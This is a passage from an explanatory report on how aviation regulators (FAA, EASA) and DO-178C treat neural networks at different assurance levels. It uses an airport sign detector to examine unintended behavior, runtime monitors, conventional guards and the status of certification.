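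The FAA set out its general approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which includes a chapter on "learned AI implementations". Paul and colleagues cite the roadmap when they write that engineers can't always identify the parts of a neural network and trace them to requirements. They also cite its policy of using existing standards where possible. For that reason, they apply the Overarching Properties only to the network and its filter, and use standards such as DO-178C for the conventional components.

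They also adopt the roadmap's idea that the algorithm a model learns from its data is analogous to low-level requirements. If the learned algorithm serves as the low-level requirements, everything the network does agrees with them, including labeling billboards as stop signs. An assessor could find the mistake only by comparing the network's behavior with the high-level requirements or with what the stakeholders wanted. Paul and colleagues partly address this problem in their argument for intent, which requires the development data to suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. But a network can also learn the billboard mistake from correct pictures if none of them shows a billboard.

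The roadmap doesn't make the Overarching Properties an accepted means of compliance. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were still considering them as the foundation for one. For now, an applicant who wants to use innocuity has to persuade the FAA in an individual project, for example through an issue paper.

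## For which levels of criticality is the evidence accepted?

A trained model can meet DO-178C's objectives at level D. EASA will at first consider models built with supervised learning up to level C on aircraft, but does not yet accept them at levels A and B. Approval at the lower levels wouldn't mean that the applicant has shown that the model is free of unintended behavior, because DO-178C requires little evidence about this at level D, and EASA lets applicants make up for some missing evidence with monitors, backups and people who can override the system.

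### One network at three assurance levels

The assurance level depends on what a failure would do to the aircraft, so the same network can have a different level in each system that uses it. Dmitriev and colleagues planned three hypothetical systems around their airport sign detector. The last column shows what could happen in each if the detector took a red billboard for a sign:

| System | What it does with a sign | Level | Possible effect of the billboard |
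|---|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads the sign aloud to the pilot | D | The pilot hears about a sign that isn't there |
| Safety monitor | Warns of a "do not enter" sign, then brakes if the pilot doesn't react | C | The airplane brakes on an open taxiway |
| Autonomous taxiing | Uses signs to locate and control an aircraft that taxis itself | B or A, depending on the aircraft category | The aircraft stops or takes a wrong turn |

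The model has the same weights and makes the same mistake in all three cases. Test results from the flight bag would still be valid for the safety monitor, but the applicant would need more evidence.

### Why a network can meet level D

Only nine of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives apply at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues set aside two. One concerns keeping components of different levels apart on a shared computer, and the other concerns parameter data files, which they had decided not to use for the weights. The remaining seven deal with the high-level requirements, tests of the finished program against those requirements, and whether the tests cover every requirement.

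None of the seven requires anyone to understand the weights, provided that the applicant treats the trained network as the software's low-level requirements, as Dmitriev and colleagues do. They borrowed this idea from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for software that is designed as executable models, such as control diagrams, and then coded from them. At level D, DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so the applicant doesn't have to trace or review the network. The high-level requirements remain ordinary text, such as the minimum size of a sign the detector must recognize.

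In their case study, the researchers also treated the training data as part of the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed the pictures for accuracy and consistency. To show that the tests covered every requirement, the researchers sorted the test pictures into folders named after the requirements. Reviewers then checked that each requirement had tests.

The detector at first scored lower on the test data than on the validation data. The team traced most of the failures to imprecise labels and to conditions with too few training pictures. After corrections, average precision exceeded 99% on the simulated and real test pictures combined.

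The robustness tests included a direct check for unintended behavior. Besides dark and hazy scenes, they contained pictures of objects with text that weren't signs, where the detector was supposed to report nothing. But the team calculated one score for all the robustness pictures, with a pass mark of 95%, and counted a dark or hazy scene as correct if the detector reported nothing. If 95 of 100 pictures were dark or hazy and the other five showed billboards, a detector that reported nothing in the first 95 and a sign on all five billboards would pass.

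Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a model like theirs can meet every applicable objective at level D. They did not run the network on aircraft hardware or carry out a formal safety assessment, but they argue convincingly that conventional methods would work for the hardware tests. However, meeting the level D objectives shows little about unintended behavior, since even the gear warning routine with its forgotten branch could meet them.

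In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose giving level D systems a certification score from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted sum of scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management, and 80 or more counts as "strong assurance". With equal weights, a system could reach 80 by scoring only 20 for verification and 100 for the other three processes. A single score is convenient for comparing systems, but good record-keeping shouldn't be able to compensate for a dangerous behavior that testers have found.

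### What fails at level C

At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply, and the applicant has to account for the network itself. Dmitriev and colleagues identify these problems:

| What level C requires | Result for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Tracing the low-level requirements to the requirements above them | Not achievable, because nobody can match weights to functions |
| Reviewing the low-level requirements for accuracy and consistency | Not feasible by reading the weights, but tests may serve instead |
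| Showing that tests cover the low-level requirements | Not achievable, because nobody can say which test covers which part of the network |
| Measuring statement coverage | Achievable, but almost meaningless |

DO-331 helps with the reviews by letting applicants use simulation of a model as evidence for most of the objectives on verifying low-level requirements, as long as they also verify the simulation cases. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that running a network on test data is similar enough to count as simulation. Using this evidence would not solve the problems with tracing and test coverage.

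A network easily meets the structural coverage objective at level C, so that objective does not stop an applicant. An assessor who checked only whether each objective was met would worry about tracing and might overlook the coverage report, which is at least as misleading.

Levels B and A add stricter coverage measures and require independent checks for more of the objectives. The stricter measures are not hard to meet for a program with very few branches, and independent reviewers can't interpret the weights any better than the developers can. Under DO-178C, the largest increase in difficulty is therefore from Level D to Level C.

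Dmitriev and colleagues suggest four ways to fill the gap, all of which they were still evaluating:

- *Redundancy*: two dissimilar components do the same job, so each might qualify for level D instead of C.
- *Neural coverage*: engineers measure which neurons the tests have activated and how strongly.
- *Scenario tests*: a computer generates many sequences of events and concentrates on those most likely to reveal a failure.
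- *Activation monitoring*: engineers record each neuron's range of values on normal inputs, and the system raises an alarm in flight if a value falls outside it.

Activation monitoring is the most interesting method for unintended behavior because it could detect an input that affects the network in an unfamiliar way, without engineers having to know what to look for. It would probably miss the billboard because the billboard activates the network much as a red sign does, which is why the detector makes that mistake. Neural coverage has a similar weakness, since a set of tests might activate every neuron without including the combination that produces the mistake.

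### EASA's limits

EASA sets its limit one level higher than Dmitriev and colleagues, because it replaces the objectives that fail at level C with its own. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept only constituents with no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. It does not accept a model that keeps learning in service at any level.

EASA gives two reasons for the limit on supervised learning. Operators have little experience with systems approved under the guidance, and anticipated means of compliance for "a number of challenging objectives" at the highest levels "are not yet available". EASA describes some of these means as even less mature for unsupervised learning. Its example is the generalization bounds under LM-04, which are too loose for large networks even when the data have labels.

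By EASA's own comparison of levels, its limit is one step stricter for air traffic management software than for aircraft. Air traffic management software has its own scales, on which 1 is the most demanding level. EASA excludes levels 1 and 2 on the SWAL scale (software assurance level) and levels 1 to 3 on the AL scale (assurance level). However, its table of objectives lists SWAL 2 and AL 3 in the same column as aircraft level C, which EASA accepts.

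| Route to approval | Most demanding level open to a trained model |
|---|---|
| DO-178C alone, as Dmitriev and colleagues analyze it | D |
| EASA, supervised learning, aircraft | C |
| EASA, supervised learning, air traffic | SWAL 3 or AL 4 |
| EASA, unsupervised learning | D, SWAL 4 or AL 5 |
| Draft 7 of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard | C for airborne items |

EASA also forbids reducing the assurance level of items inside a constituent. This appears to rule out the first suggestion on Dmitriev and colleagues' list, at least if both dissimilar components belong to the same constituent. The rule makes sense for trained models because they can make the same mistakes, as the three perception units did in the runway alignment study.

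#### How the objectives vary with the level

Within these limits, Chapter D of Issue 02 grades each objective by assurance level. Depending on the level, the applicant must satisfy the objective with independent checking, must satisfy it without needing independent checking, or may choose whether to satisfy it. Some objectives apply only when the AI system has a larger role, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

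EASA varies the depth of AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation with the level of criticality, but it always requires the full trustworthiness analysis, which includes the safety assessment. Even an applicant at level D therefore has to consider what effects the model's wrong outputs could have.

An AI system's assurance level is largely independent of its role. EASA notes that a Level 1A system, which only helps people perceive or understand a situation, could still be safety-critical. If pilots in fog can see the runway only through an enhanced camera picture, an obstacle missing from that picture could be disastrous, even though the system controls nothing.

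### Would the newer drafts move the limits?

EASA's first formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, is more general than the concept paper. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, drawing on an analysis by the training company CAE, describes the proposal's requirements as high-level and technology-neutral. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. Issue 02 of the concept paper is therefore still the latest finished statement of which levels EASA will accept.

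Proposed Issue 03 may allow some movement. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes giving credit for a *net safety benefit*. If an applicant demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall, the required assurance level could drop by one. The essay reports three restrictions:

- The reduction is never available for the most catastrophic failure conditions.
- The level can't drop below a set minimum.
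- A dedicated EASA governance board decides each case.

The idea has a sound basis. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails, without giving the equipment credit for accidents it prevents. A runway warning that is occasionally wrong may save many more lives than it endangers, and keeping it out of aircraft until its evidence is perfect would forgo that benefit in the meantime.

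But lowering the assurance level would remove evidence about the failures that could cancel the benefit. Suppose analysts estimate from past accidents that a system would prevent ten accidents in a decade and that its known faults would cause one, for a net benefit of nine fewer accidents. This calculation leaves out undiscovered unintended behavior, and a lower assurance level makes that behavior less likely to be found before approval. Under DO-178C, for example, a drop from C to D would remove every objective in the table above that is hard for networks to meet. Under EASA's guidance, a drop from B to C would matter more, because it could bring a system within the present limit, if that limit doesn't change.

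According to the essay, applicants could also gather experience in *shadow operations*, in which the system runs on real flights or at real airports but nobody relies on it. Engineers could run the sign detector this way at dozens of airports and compare its reports with the actual signs. They would find a billboard mistake the first time it occurred there, without having to imagine it beforehand. This would be better evidence about unintended behavior than most of what EASA's objectives produce, although the engineers could still miss mistakes that occur only at other airports or in rare weather.

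The draft reportedly sets strict criticality limits for large language models and other off-the-shelf models. These models have many more abilities than any single aviation task requires, so their unused functions would be especially hard to list or block.

### Safety risk mitigation

Under objective SRM-01, the applicant determines whether the evidence for explainability and learning assurance is sufficient or whether the system needs an additional layer of protection. The decision depends on how fully the applicant has met the objectives for both, any in-service experience, the AI system's role and its criticality. SRM-02 requires the applicant to add any protection needed.

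EASA states that this protection is meant to minimize the probability that the constituent produces "unintended or unexplainable outputs". However, the methods it suggests can keep such an output from affecting the flight without preventing the network from producing it. One method is to monitor the constituent's output, shut the AI system down when the output is wrong, and continue with a conventional backup. Another is to let the user switch the system off.

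The applicant can use mitigation only to make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, not in the safety assessment, information security or ethics. The safety assessment also has to cover the mitigation, and may require it to be sufficiently independent of the AI constituent. For instance, if a monitor used the same camera as the sign detector, a dirty lens could disable both.

#### What the monitors would catch

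Several of EASA's explainability objectives require monitoring during operation. The table compares how these monitors and a pilot would respond to a red billboard on a clear day:

| Safeguard | What it checks | Response to the billboard |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor (EXP-05) | Whether inputs have the expected ranges and distribution | Probably none, because the picture is ordinary |
| Confidence monitor (EXP-04 and EXP-07) | Whether the system is confident enough in its output | None, if the network is confidently wrong |
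| Output monitor (EXP-06) | Whether outputs stay within set performance limits | None, if the reported sign has a plausible size and position |
| Pilot | Whether the report matches the view outside | Probably rejects the report, if looking outside |

The organization also uses the system's recorded data for continuous safety assessment. If several crews complain about the same spot at an airport, investigators can look up the pictures and find the billboard that caused the problem. This method finds problems after they occur, so it suits a system that reads signs aloud much better than one that applies the brakes.

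A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. The sign detector's camera takes at least ten pictures a second. If a monitor wrongly rejects one ordinary picture in 1,000 and shuts the system down each time, it will do so about every 100 seconds. A pilot would soon turn the system off. Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the shutdown, but the system then acts on bad outputs for longer.

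A person is the most flexible safeguard in the table because a pilot can recognize a billboard without any instructions about billboards. EASA tries to protect this advantage by requiring applicants to avoid over-reliance on the AI system and to assess whether its users will lose skills. But a pilot who has heard thousands of correct announcements may stop checking them. With the safety monitor, the pilot also has only moments to recognize the mistake and override the brakes.

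### Can a conventional program guard a network?

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes the general case for relying on guards. Engineers have traditionally had to understand the behavior of a critical component almost completely before trusting it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want to trust the learned component as little as possible. Engineers would surround it with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional software with strong assurance. If a guard is simple enough to verify fully and can stop every dangerous output, the applicant doesn't have to find the network's unintended behaviors.

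The ACAS Xu design with its safety net works this way, because the checking module needs only a few numbers to determine whether to use the network. Dmitriev and colleagues also point to an industry standard for such arrangements, ASTM F3269. Typically, a monitor checks a complex function and switches control to a simpler one when there is a risk of breaching a safety limit.

Guards work best when they can check an action without examining how the network produced it. Dmitriev and colleagues, for example, intend the safety monitor to work only during taxiing and within a certain range of speeds. A conventional program can enforce these limits using the airplane's measured speed, so the network couldn't trigger the brakes during a takeoff run. This guard would prevent the most dangerous result of every false detection, including those with causes nobody has anticipated.

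The same guard can't catch a missed sign. To detect that the network has overlooked a "do not enter" sign, the guard would have to detect the sign itself, which is the network's task. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty. Many systems that act in the physical world can't have a useful guard without machine learning, because the guard has to perceive the surroundings too. An applicant who builds a second network to check the first must then provide evidence about the second.

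Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing the trust placed in such guards by using several diverse layers and restricting each to a very narrow set of conditions. For the sign detector, conventional software could compare the airplane's position from satellite navigation with a map of the airport's signs, because this requires no image recognition. The comparison would expose both the billboard and a missed permanent sign. It would fail if the map were out of date, the position were wrong or workers had put up a temporary sign, but these causes have little to do with the network's mistakes, so the comparison and the network are unlikely to fail together.

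Some tasks have no such alternative source of information. A camera used to detect small aircraft without transponders is useful because no other equipment reports them. A conventional guard could reject a maneuver that would overstress the airplane or fly it into the ground, but it couldn't detect that the camera had missed an aircraft.

The problem becomes harder as people do less of the monitoring. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 includes "delegated oversight" for advanced automation, in which an independent system monitors in place of a human. To replace a pilot who would recognize a billboard, that system might need perception at least as good as the detector's, and its designers would then have to answer the same questions about unintended behavior.

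### Has EASA certified a system yet?

In its 2020 AI roadmap, EASA did not expect to certify a machine learning system before 2025. Dubois later reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first applications might come within 12 months, starting with runway overrun awareness and alerting systems, followed by traffic detection. By the beginning of December 2026, there appeared to be no public announcement that EASA had certified either kind of system as an AI application.

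EASA certified a runway overrun system for Embraer's E2 family of jets in 2026, as Cardoso (2026) reported that July in *Embraer E2 recebe certificação para alerta de excursão de pista na Europa*. The system monitors landing performance and warns the crew of a possible runway excursion. This isn't evidence that EASA has approved AI, because conventional software can do the same job by calculating the stopping distance from measurements such as speed and position.

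The systems shown at EASA's AI conference in September 2026 were mostly tools to assist people. EASA selected ten finalists from 50 submissions for a competition there. According to Ryan, they included a tool that helps crews compare options, one that analyzes safety reports and one that assists certification engineers. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes the crew tool, stressed that the pilot remains the decision-maker. The selection fits EASA's limits, since a person can check the output of each of these tools before acting on it, but being a finalist does not mean that a tool is approved.

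EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through *special conditions*, which are requirements it sets for a particular product when the existing rules don't cover a new feature. In those projects, EASA will have to decide how much evidence about unintended behavior is enough for a real product. There appears to be no public account yet of the assurance levels involved or the evidence EASA has accepted.
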